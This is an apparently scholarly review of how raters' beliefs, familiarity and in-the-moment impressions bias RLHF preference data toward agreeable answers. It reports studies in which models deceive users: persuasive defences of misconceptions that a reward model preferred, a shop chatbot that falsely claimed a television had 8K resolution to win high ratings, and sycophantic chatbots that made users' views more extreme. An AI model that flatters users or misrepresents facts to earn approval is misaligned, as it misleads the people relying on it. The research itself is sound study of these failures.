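In 1983, Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard showed that people are more likely to accept a logical argument when they find its conclusion believable. They asked participants to judge only whether a conclusion followed from its premises, not whether it was true. In one example, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which most people would reject. It doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although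 everybody knows this is true. Participants accepted 89% of valid arguments when the conclusion was believable and 56% when it wasn't. For invalid arguments the rates were 71% and 10%, so participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

Psychologists disagree about what produces these figures. Evans and colleagues suggested that people examine an argument more carefully when they dislike its conclusion. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued in 2010 that belief doesn't change how well people reason and just makes them readier to answer "valid". The dispute matters less to developers than to psychologists, because a rater who reasons equally well about both answers but is readier to approve the believable one still picks A. But it matters more when developers choose a remedy, because if Dube and colleagues are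 right, getting raters to reason harder might not remove the bias.

What readers are told about who wrote an argument can also affect how logical it seems. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments on a five-point scale. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Every group saw the same comments, but the researchers varied what they said about who wrote them. The fallacious comments averaged 3.35 when labelled as human-written, 2.53 when labelled as AI-written and 2.40 without a label. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label. The experiment tested labels rather than prior beliefs, but here too something outside the argument changed how logical flawed reasoning seemed.

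A rater could still catch the mistake by thinking again. In four experiments with 300 participants altogether, Valerie Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook (2011) studied when people do so. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind on a reasoning problem and rated how right it felt. They could then take as long as they wanted to reconsider. When the first answer felt less right, people spent longer rethinking it and changed it more often. This "feeling of rightness", as Thompson and colleagues called it, was stronger when the first answer had come quickly.

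This gives familiar misconceptions an advantage. When a belief comes to mind at once, the rater judges quickly, the quick judgment feels right, and the rater loses the main reason to look again. An unfamiliar correct answer is more likely to make the rater hesitate, so the rater may examine it more closely than the misconception. Thompson and colleagues measured this feeling of rightness but didn't control it, so their results show that it predicts reconsideration without establishing that it causes it. Their participants also solved problems themselves, and choosing between two finished answers may work somewhat differently.

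Researchers often explain such results by dividing the mind into a fast, intuitive system and a slow, deliberate one, a division Daniel Kahneman popularized. The case about raters needs only the more modest claim that people check less when they feel sure, and that they can feel sure for reasons unrelated to the truth. The two-system account itself is disputed. David Melnikoff and John Bargh objected in 2018 that the supposed features of each system, such as being fast, unconscious and effortless, don't reliably occur together. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2017) found that people who ended up with the correct answer to a reasoning problem had often given it as their very first response, so intuition doesn't always produce an error that deliberation has to correct.

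### How people judge AI systems

Most of this psychology research used trivia statements and logic puzzles. Research on AI systems suggests that expectations affect ratings there too, although the kind of expectation varies between experiments.

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) varied what people expected of a model. They gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models to use for creating an image, writing a job-related message and inventing funny acronyms. Before starting, each person read a page that either described the model accurately or presented it as a stronger or weaker one. People who read an inflated description expected the model to be more intelligent, rating it 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 among those who read an unflattering one. The gap narrowed after people used the models but didn't close. The descriptions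 had no detectable effect on the quality of the work, which depended on the model people actually used.

The researchers then looked at what predicted changes in people's impressions of the model, measured on one scale for usefulness and ease of use and another for intelligence. The quality of the work had almost no relation to either change (standardised coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11). Whether the model had met people's expectations predicted both changes much better (0.47 and 0.50), and so did how much more capable people felt working with it (0.47 and 0.36).

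These figures probably overstate the contrast. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades correlated at only about 0.3 with those of human judges, who agreed with one another no better. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest link between quality and impressions. Saying that a model exceeded expectations is also close to saying that one's opinion of it improved. The experiment concerned overall impressions of a named model rather than choices between two answers. A model's reputation can influence an ordinary user who clicks thumbs up in a branded chatbot, but not a contractor who doesn't know which model wrote an answer.

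Beliefs about what a system can do can also change which behaviour people prefer. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car choosing between a short road along a cliff and a longer, safer one. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly and worse if it sometimes swerves. In a simplified version, the safe choice is worth 0 points, and the risky one leads to a state from which the system either gains 10 points or loses 10. A rater who thinks the system will gain the points 70% of the time values the risky choice at $0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 10 = 4$ points and prefers it. A rater who thinks it will gain them 40% of the time values the risky choice at −2 and prefers the safe one. Dandekar and colleagues put values like these into the same kind of formula that turns scores into choices in RLHF,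 so a preference depends on both what the system has just done and what the rater thinks it will do next.

The researchers tested whether people behave this way by showing one group a video of a simulated car driving well, another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third no video. All three groups then compared pairs of clips in which the car drove legally, quickly in one and cautiously in the other. People who saw the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who saw the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group and used only the answers in which they reported extreme confidence.

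Using prior beliefs in this way can improve a rating. If the car really does swerve, a rater who knows this gives better guidance than one who assumes it drives perfectly. In Dandekar and colleagues' simulations, preferences based on a correct belief about the system's ability usually produced the best results, but when 10% of the system's moves were random, preferences that assumed perfect control did better.

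Raters may judge an answer's quality by its appearance when they have little else to go on. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators judge chatbot answers in three rounds. The evaluators tended to reward long, dense answers and many references, whether or not the references were reliable or relevant. In one test, the researchers asked what changes a nonexistent UNESCO charter had made. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter but listed changes anyway, and no evaluator objected. All three evaluators belonged to the research team and the analysis was largely qualitative, so the study can't show how common this is. Still, the evaluators missed some errors even though they study AI for a living and were looking for mistakes.

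*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye, Globig and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people prefer a chatbot that shares their opinions, which the three studies above did not. Its three experiments involved 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Participants talked to chatbots that either validated or challenged their views. They consistently preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose to use them. They also saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

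The judgments about bias matter most for step 1 because participants took agreement as a sign of fairness. If they had merely enjoyed agreement, a company could ask them to set enjoyment aside and rate accuracy or fairness instead. But a separate question about bias would have rewarded the agreeing chatbots too. Participants may have been right that the disagreeing chatbots were biased, since the researchers had designed those to push back. But the agreeing chatbots presented facts one-sidedly, which made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain. Rathje and colleagues found that participants' enjoyment came from the validation instead. The topics were political, so the results may not fully apply to questions like the one about sugar, where people's identities are less at stake.

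### When relying on prior beliefs is good practice

A rater who ignored everything they knew would rate poorly. Most beliefs that people bring to everyday questions are true, and a rater is right to reject an answer that places the Eiffel Tower in Lyon. Suppose 80% of the claims a rater holds with 80% confidence are true. When one answer agrees with such a claim and the other contradicts it, choosing the agreeing answer will be right 80% of the time. The rater can't do better without checking or hearing a persuasive argument. A developer who discarded ratings based on prior beliefs would lose most of what raters know.

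Hiring several raters makes the practice even safer if they make different mistakes but, as the jury theorem implies, not if most of them believe the same myth. Personal experience may not correct them either, because a belief can change how people interpret what they see. In 1994 Daniel Hoover and Richard Milich told some mothers that their sons had just had a large dose of sugar. All the boys had drunk a sugar-free placebo, but these mothers rated their sons as more hyperactive than other mothers did. Many parents' memories of wild birthday parties are therefore not independent evidence that sugar makes children hyperactive.

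The model's errors also need to be independent of the rater's. Lu and Yin draw this condition from research on human advice, which found that agreement is a good guide to an adviser's quality when the two people judge independently, and a poor one when they share a bias. The worked example assumed that an unreliable model guesses at random. Suppose instead that it always gives the popular answer. In the 200 imagined cases, the 100 reliable models still blame sugar 80 times and clear it 20 times, but the 100 unreliable ones now blame it every time. An answer that blames sugar comes from a reliable model in 80 cases out of 180, or 44%, and an answer that clears sugar must come from a reliable one. A rater with the same belief about sugar should now trust the model less when it agrees and more when it doesn't.

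Real chatbots fall somewhere between these extremes. They learn from text that contains the same misconceptions their raters hold, and they often adapt to the user. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) observes that someone who asks whether films are getting longer is likely to get an affirming reply, and so is someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. Such agreement is not evidence that either user is right. A rational rater who knew this would discount the agreement, but the participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments considered chatbots that agreed with them unbiased.

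The reasons given in an answer can sometimes overcome a rater's prior belief without a separate check. The worked example reduced each answer to a yes or a no, but a good version of answer B could describe trials in which neither the parents nor the children knew who had eaten sugar. A rater who understood why that matters might change their mind on the spot. They would have to read the explanation carefully, though, and belief bias and the feeling of rightness both make that less likely for the answer that seems wrong. Raters who use an AI assistant to check answers can also fall into confirmation bias and accept mainly the help that supports their first view.

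The damage from this depends on how often raters choose between an answer that repeats a misconception they share and one that corrects it. Only preference datasets can show how often that happens.

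## Whose belief the ratings reward, and what preference data show

Raters may pick a false answer because the user believes it or because they believe it themselves. In the sugar example the user only asked a question, so the rater who chose answer A was following the rater's own belief. Shapira and colleagues call a rater's tendency to do this self-agreement. Another user might write that her son goes wild after birthday cake and that she is going to ban sugar. A rater who knows about the trials might still pick an answer that agrees with her, because it sounds kinder. The tendency to favour answers that match the user's stated view can be called user-agreement.

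User-agreement would teach a model to tell each user what that user already thinks, so it would blame sugar when one parent does and say sugar isn't to blame when another does. Self-agreement would teach it to give everyone the raters' view, even a user who correctly doubts it. Hiring more raters also affects the two differently. If half the raters believe a claim and half don't, self-agreement largely cancels out, but user-agreement remains because every rater leans toward whatever the user said. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can therefore learn that agreement is good even from a dataset that covers both sides of an issue.

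### Four combinations

The table below shows how often raters would pick a false answer over a true one, depending on who holds the misconception and whose view sways the rater. The figures are calculated with Bradley and Terry's formula, using invented strengths. In the first two columns of figures, the answer that matches the view swaying the rater leads by 1.5 points. In the last column, matching the rater's own view is worth 1 point and matching the user's is worth 0.5.

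| Who holds the misconception | Only the user's view counts | Only the rater's view counts | Both count, the rater's more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| User only | 82% | 18% | 38% |
| Rater only | 18% | 82% | 62% |
| Neither | 18% | 18% | 18% |

Researchers can tell whether raters follow the user's belief or their own only where the two beliefs differ, because when they match, each tendency predicts the same rating. If raters know better but still favor an answer that repeats the user's mistake, they are deferring to the user. Raters who favor a myth that the user correctly rejects are following their own belief.

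The table applies only when everyone has a view and the user states theirs. When the user only asks a question, user-agreement cannot affect the rater's choice, but the rater's own belief still can. When the rater has no view either, the choice depends on other things, such as which answer sounds more certain or more familiar. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends giving such raters an "unsure" option instead of forcing a choice.

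### When the same person asks and rates

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters' bias toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, which they call author-coupled labelling. A user who states a misconception usually believes it, so if that user rates the answers, the bias always favours the false one. An independent rater might not share the belief, which should weaken the bias. The researchers predict that author-coupled ratings produce more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than independent ratings do.

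Having strangers rate the answers, instead of the users who asked, should help more with users' unusual beliefs than with popular ones like the sugar myth. Suppose 30% of people hold a misconception, raters ignore the user's view, and a rater's own belief gives the matching answer a one-point lead. Users who state the misconception and rate the answers themselves would pick the false answer 73% of the time. Randomly chosen strangers would pick it about 41% of the time, so most of their choices would be correct. But if 90% of people hold the misconception, strangers would pick the false answer about 68% of the time, and separating the two roles would gain little.

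Author-coupled labelling can also make one tendency look like the other. If people who believe the sugar myth say so in their prompts and then pick answers that confirm it, the winning answer will agree with the user in many cases. A reward model trained on these data could learn to favour agreement with users in general, even though the raters were only picking the answers they preferred.

Shapira and colleagues don't test the conjecture. Their experiments measure how existing reward models score answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user, but they don't vary who supplied the ratings. A proper test would have the person who wrote each prompt and a stranger rate the same pair of answers. The most-studied public datasets can't replace that test, because in all of them the raters wrote many or all of the prompts.

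The best-known preference dataset is Anthropic's HH-RLHF, named for "helpful and harmless". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and asked it for help with any task that involves only text. At each step, the worker saw two replies and had to choose the "more helpful and honest" one. (In a separate part of the project, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one.) The workers were therefore rating replies to their own requests, but a paid worker who has to keep thinking of requests may not believe everything in them. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant. They also wrote that techniques other than pure human feedback might train honesty more effectively.

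Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read two replies, usually from different models, and vote for one. The visitors are real users, and many presumably care about the answer.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset mixes the two arrangements. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that they hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour. Each person chose among four replies. Some conversations opened with a prompt the researchers had written and others with the rater's own, but raters wrote every later message.

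InstructGPT's training data came closer to independent labelling, since contractors mostly rated answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers.

### Features that predict a choice

The first systematic evidence came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined which qualities in an answer predicted that a rater would choose it. They drew 15,000 pairs of answers at random from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 then compared the two answers in each pair on a list of qualities, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or funnier, and which agreed better with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. They recorded each comparison as +1, −1, or 0 for a tie.

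With 23 such features for every pair, the researchers fitted a model much like the Bradley–Terry formula. Every feature $i$ has a weight $\alpha_i$, and

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_1\phi_1 + \dots + \alpha_{23}\phi_{23})}},$$

where $\phi_i$ records which answer has more of that feature. If two answers differ on only one feature and its weight is 0.24, the answer that has more of it has a 56% chance of being chosen.

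A single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by up to about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors. It stayed near the top when Sharma and colleagues refitted the model with a sixth of the data left out, and again with individual features removed, though in some versions an assertive tone predicted choices better. Raters also favored more truthful answers, other things being equal. On pairs set aside for testing, the 23 features predicted the rater's choice 71.3% of the time. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, was right about 72% of the time.

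An effect of 6 points is small for any one comparison, though it would still matter if it showed that raters reward agreement with false beliefs. The analysis can't show that, partly because the questions about agreement covered the user's preferences as well as beliefs. If a user asks for a recipe without nuts, an answer that leaves them out agrees better with the user and is also the better answer. The questions also didn't separate true beliefs from false ones. The truthfulness feature should reduce this problem, but only as far as GPT-4 could tell which answer was true.

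The analysis also cannot distinguish a preference for answers that agree with the user from a preference for answers that agree with the rater. The HH-RLHF workers chose between answers to their own messages, so a worker who preferred agreement may have been acting as a satisfied user or just recognising a familiar belief. Either would give the agreement feature a positive weight.

### Convincing defences of false claims

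For their second experiment, which used independent raters, Sharma and colleagues assembled 266 misconceptions, such as the claim that sugar makes kids hyperactive. About half came from TruthfulQA, a test of common false beliefs, and *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked them.

For each misconception, the researchers imagined a user who states it and asks for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained why the claim was wrong, while the other defended the claim. To write the false answers, the researchers told a model to deceive people with subtle, persuasive arguments, sampled 4,096 attempts and used a reward model to pick the best. They describe no such selection for the corrections, so the false answers had an advantage.

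Five crowdworkers judged which answer in each pair was better, making 1,330 comparisons in all. Their ratings were strictly in-the-moment, because they saw only the prompt and the two answers and were told not to check facts elsewhere.

The workers usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. Difficulty was measured by the probability that Claude 2, a model Anthropic released in 2023, assigned to the claim being true. The sugar claim was in the sixth of eight difficulty levels.

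The imagined user stated the misconception at every level, so difficulty should have made no difference if user-agreement alone swayed the workers. Self-agreement would explain the decline if the workers believed the same claims that Claude 2 found plausible. But the decline could also come from workers with no opinion, who would find it harder to see through a good argument for a plausible claim than for an absurd one. Nobody asked the workers what they believed, so either explanation is possible.

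The measure of difficulty is also rough. Claude 2 put the probability of truth below 1% for 76% of the misconceptions, which means much of the scale distinguishes between very small numbers. Sharma and colleagues defend it partly by noting that workers did worse on the claims it ranked as harder, but the scale was supposed to explain that result. They also acknowledge that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. That risk looks greatest at the hard end, which includes the arguable claim that processed and junk food have made human diets worse, so a worker who sided with the user there wasn't necessarily fooled.

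The researchers gave the same kind of choice to the reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from the HH-RLHF comparisons. When the truthful answer was a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", the reward model scored the persuasive falsehood higher 95% of the time, probably largely because it favored a full paragraph over a dismissive sentence. When the truthful answer included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the falsehood, but on the hardest misconceptions, which sound the most plausible, the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time.

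### Agreement the user deserves

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, Meta, October 2026) questions whether the preference for agreement is a fault, and argues that a model should agree with people when they are right. The researchers therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones before looking at what raters preferred.

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept the 41,783 in which the user had made at least one claim. An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, sorted each claim into one of seven categories, including valid, invalid, contested and unsupported. It also rated each answer on a seven-point scale of agreeability, from a strong challenge to explicit validation. The researchers then calculated the percentage of cases in which the preferred answer was more agreeable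 than the rejected one, and the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The margin is the difference between the two.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

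Ties were the most common result in every dataset. They made up most comparisons in Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and in those comparisons the rater's choice had no bearing on agreement. When the answers differed, raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF figure is close to what Sharma and colleagues found in the same dataset with a different method, though the Meta calculation doesn't adjust for other qualities of the answers. The two studies' interpretations of the preference differ more than their estimates of its size.

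Much of the preference was for warranted agreement. On valid factual claims, where raters are right to prefer agreement, the margin was +14.5% in HH-RLHF, +14.2% in Chatbot Arena and +4.1% in Community Alignment. The grader also flagged inappropriate agreement, where an answer fails to challenge a claim it should have challenged. Preferred answers were flagged more often than rejected ones, but only by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They were also less likely to challenge a valid claim, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively, so some of what looks like a preference for flattery is a reasonable dislike of being wrongly contradicted.

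The datasets diverged when users were wrong. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin toward agreement was +23.4% in Chatbot Arena, +3.4% in HH-RLHF and −2.3% in Community Alignment. The Arena margin is larger than the margin for valid factual claims in any of the datasets. Arena visitors vote on answers to their own prompts, so someone who described a quarrel with a friend and drew the wrong conclusion would have been voting on whether to be told they were wrong.

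HH-RLHF raters also wrote their own prompts but showed only a small margin, which weakens the support this result gives the author-coupling conjecture. (Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe these workers as judging "as if they had written the requests", but in Bai and colleagues' account they did write them.) The margin may be larger for Arena visitors because they were asking about their own lives, while the workers were inventing requests for pay. If so, the tilt depends on the rater holding the belief, as self-agreement requires, and writing the prompt matters only as a sign of that. But the datasets also differ in topics, models and instructions, so the comparison can't establish this explanation.

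The grader also noted how open each user seemed to disagreement. On valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the margin toward agreement was +21.8% when users seemed closed to disagreement and +13.4% when they seemed open to it. HH-RLHF and Community Alignment showed the same pattern. People who write as if they won't accept correction probably hold their beliefs firmly, and in these datasets they were usually also the raters. When the stakes were high, the margin was larger in Chatbot Arena but smaller in HH-RLHF.

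Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. The evidence supports that conclusion but is less reassuring about factual misconceptions. In an appendix that breaks down the choices of Community Alignment's American raters, the margin toward agreement was larger on invalid factual claims (+10.1%) than on valid ones (+3.4%), mostly because ties were less common on invalid claims. When the answers differed in agreeability, these raters chose the more agreeable one 60% of the time on invalid claims and 59% on valid ones. The figure for invalid claims is imprecise because it rests on 375 pairs drawn from about 125 choices, but it gives no sign that raters became more willing to be corrected when they were wrong.

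The AI grader is another source of uncertainty. Two other models repeated the grading, and all three sets of grades showed a positive margin in every dataset. But the models' judgments of which answer in a pair was more agreeable matched only 54% to 61% of the time, counting ties as a third option. Random grading errors would tend to shrink the measured margins, so the true preference for agreement could be somewhat stronger. Errors matter more in the narrow categories, some of which contain little more than 100 comparisons.

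Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters can be right to prefer agreement and still teach a model a broad link between agreement and reward. Suppose 90 of 100 users say something true, and raters correctly prefer the answers that agree with them. A reward model that learns to favour agreement will predict those 90 choices well, but it will also favour agreement with the ten users who are wrong, even though no rater rewarded a falsehood. The researchers didn't train a model on the three datasets to see whether this happens.

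The most important limit for the argument about prior beliefs is that Bhattacharjee and colleagues began by keeping only conversations in which the user made a claim. This filter would have excluded the original sugar example, because that user only asked whether sugar makes children hyperactive. Their margins measure agreement with users, so they don't show how often raters reward a belief of their own that no user has expressed.

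### Answers that raters never saw

Raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. If both answers blame sugar, or both correct that myth, raters can't reward one view over the other. How much their beliefs affect the data therefore depends on the models that wrote the answers.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied this problem with values instead of facts. They surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries, using 60 everyday prompts such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For most prompts, people chose between prepared answers that leaned toward opposite values, either tradition and religion versus secular reasoning or security versus self-expression. Their choices varied widely within every country. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models, and in English nearly all of the models' answers leaned toward secular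 reasoning and self-expression.

Developers usually produce answers for comparison by sampling a model several times. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues drew four answers per prompt this way, only 15% of the sets on average contained one that leaned toward traditional values. When they instead asked a model to write four answers that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. A rater with traditional views who saw an ordinary set would usually have had no such answer to choose, so the data would not have recorded those views.

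The researchers used the diverse-values method to build Community Alignment, so its raters chose among answers that were made to differ in values. That may be one reason its margins differ from those of the other datasets. But in about 70% of pairs, the two answers tied on agreeability, or how far they agreed with the user. The near-zero margin in that dataset is therefore weak evidence about how its raters would choose between an answer that confirmed their mistake and one that corrected it.

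### Familiar text

Raters also favour text that reads as typical, whether or not it agrees with anyone. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and link it to the psychology of familiarity and easy reading. They were trying to explain why trained chatbots give such similar answers, such as the same joke about coffee again and again.

To measure how typical a piece of text is, they used language models that had been through pretraining only. Such a model gives a probability to every next word or part of a word, and text that resembles much of what people have written gets a high probability. The researchers then assumed that raters score an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

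$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the pretrained model gives it, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is zero, typicality makes no difference. If it is positive, raters prefer the more typical of two equally useful answers.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimates $\alpha$ from HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness, using 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The estimate is 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the pretrained model used, with a standard error of 0.07. When an answer was one standard deviation more typical than its rival, its odds of being rated more helpful were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high as when the two were equally typical. Going from one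 standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical raised its chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

The researchers also checked four preference datasets with five smaller pretrained models. The models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 made the choices in one of the datasets, so replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias.

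Typicality could explain why raters favor a misconception that neither they nor the user believes. The claim that sugar makes children hyperactive appears in many articles and conversations, so sentences that repeat it are probably more typical than sentences about controlled trials. A rater with no opinion on the claim may find the familiar version easier to read and rate it as more helpful.

But the finding applies only indirectly to this case. HelpSteer's correctness scores are themselves ratings, so if raters believed a familiar falsehood, it would have counted as correct, and $\alpha$ would not include any advantage it gained that way. A text's probability also depends on its grammar, tone and layout, as well as its claims. Raters may prefer typical answers partly because those answers are more likely to make sense. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier research in which improbable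 text was often defective, and in which making a model's output more random increased its incoherence more than its originality.

### The missing measurement

None of these studies recorded what raters believed about a claim before they rated answers to it, so we lack a direct test of step 1 on preference ratings. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's beliefs as a stand-in for people's, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues inferred views from what users wrote. The experiments by Rathje and colleagues come closer, because their chatbots validated or challenged participants' own political views. But each participant was both the user and the rater, so the experiments can't separate agreement with the user from agreement with the rater.

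To separate self-agreement from user-agreement, an experimenter could ask raters how likely they think each of 50 claims is to be true. Some weeks later, when the raters are less likely to remember their estimates, they would compare answers to prompts about those claims. Each rater would see some prompts in which the user states the misconception, some in which the user states the truth, and some in which the user only asks. If raters' choices followed their earlier beliefs when the user only asks, that would be self-agreement. If their choices shifted when only the user's stated view changed, that would be user-agreement. Raters who had put a claim near 50% would show how much a confident or familiar answer can gain when the rater leans neither way.

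## Where first ratings and later judgments part

Step 2 of the argument is that in-the-moment ratings differ systematically from raters' considered preferences. Researchers can test part of this by having people rate an answer when it appears and again once they know its consequences.

Asking raters twice isn't enough, because ratings also change for no good reason. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Their slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the strong ones. Changes in ratings would support step 2 only if they went mostly in one direction, because of something people learned between the two ratings.

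### What the rater expects and what follows

Much advice is worth only what it leads to. If a chatbot helps someone choose a television, the advice was good if the television turns out to be what the customer needed. But a customer who rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation hasn't seen the television yet, so the rating depends on a prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call the benefit the customer predicts the foresight value. They contrast it with the hindsight value, which depends on what follows. In simplified notation,

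$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[U(s, z)\big], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\big[U(s, z)\big].$$

$s$ is the state of the world, such as which televisions have which features, and $z$ is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. $U(s, z)$ is the benefit the customer gets from acting on $z$ in world $s$. The foresight value is the average of $U$ over the worlds the customer now thinks likely, written $b$. The hindsight value is the average of $U$ over the worlds that are likely according to a separate source, $P$. What the chatbot told the customer does not affect $P$.

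A false claim can raise the foresight value just by changing what the customer believes. Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 point, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0, and the shop has nothing suitable. If the chatbot admits this, the customer leaves and both values are 0. If it recommends a television anyway, and the customer becomes 90% sure it is suitable and buys it, the foresight value rises to $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ while the hindsight value falls to −1. A lie could still raise the hindsight value by steering a customer toward a better purchase, but not by making a bad one look good.

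Some consequences take time to arrive. Liang and colleagues give each later step less weight, by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. They show that a rater who has seen $N$ steps of consequences can misjudge the difference in value between two answers by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1 - \gamma},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible results of a single step. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and results vary by at most one point per step, the largest possible error shrinks from 9 points with no waiting to about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof takes for granted that the rater can see how good each step was.

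### Training in a simulated shop

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated online shop with ten kinds of product. Each customer needed one feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and some also wanted the lowest price. The shop offered three options, each with a price and eight other features. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features, and some entries in it were blank. Two other settings, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, worked the same way.

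The researchers scored each outcome by what they call true utility. A customer who buys nothing gets 0, and one whose purchase lacks the required feature gets −1. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. In one example, two televisions had 8K resolution, one at $1,438 and the other at $1,860. Buying the cheaper one would score 1, and the other 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

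The chatbots were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the raters used in training were simulated. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, decided what to buy and chose which of two shops had given better service. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each setting. They trained one version of each chatbot on judgments the simulated customer made right after the conversation, and the other on judgments it made after learning how the purchase had turned out.

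In the television example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that a third set, at $1,010, had 8K resolution, although its listing gave no resolution. The customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set. Across the shop tests, simulated customers gave one Llama-2 chatbot trained on immediate ratings an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average true utility was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. With hindsight training, average utility was 0.18, or 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes in place of the larger one. Training on immediate ratings also raised immediate satisfaction and lowered utility for restaurant and course advice.

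### What real shoppers thought afterwards

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use the shop. Half talked to a Llama-3 chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half to one trained with hindsight. Each person asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, while non-buyers got no new information. Everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

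| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost equal, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to choose the chatbot that served its customers better. First ratings had no detectable correlation with true utility among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings (p = 0.47), but did correlate with it among people who used the other chatbot (p = 0.0005).

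The second group also works as a control. Ratings fell only for the chatbot that often misled people. If they had fallen because people were tired of the task, or because high ratings have more room to fall than to rise, they should have fallen for both chatbots. First ratings of the more truthful chatbot were, on average, a fair guide to later ones. So the gap that step 2 describes depends on the answers as well as the raters, and it can be close to zero when the answers are honest.

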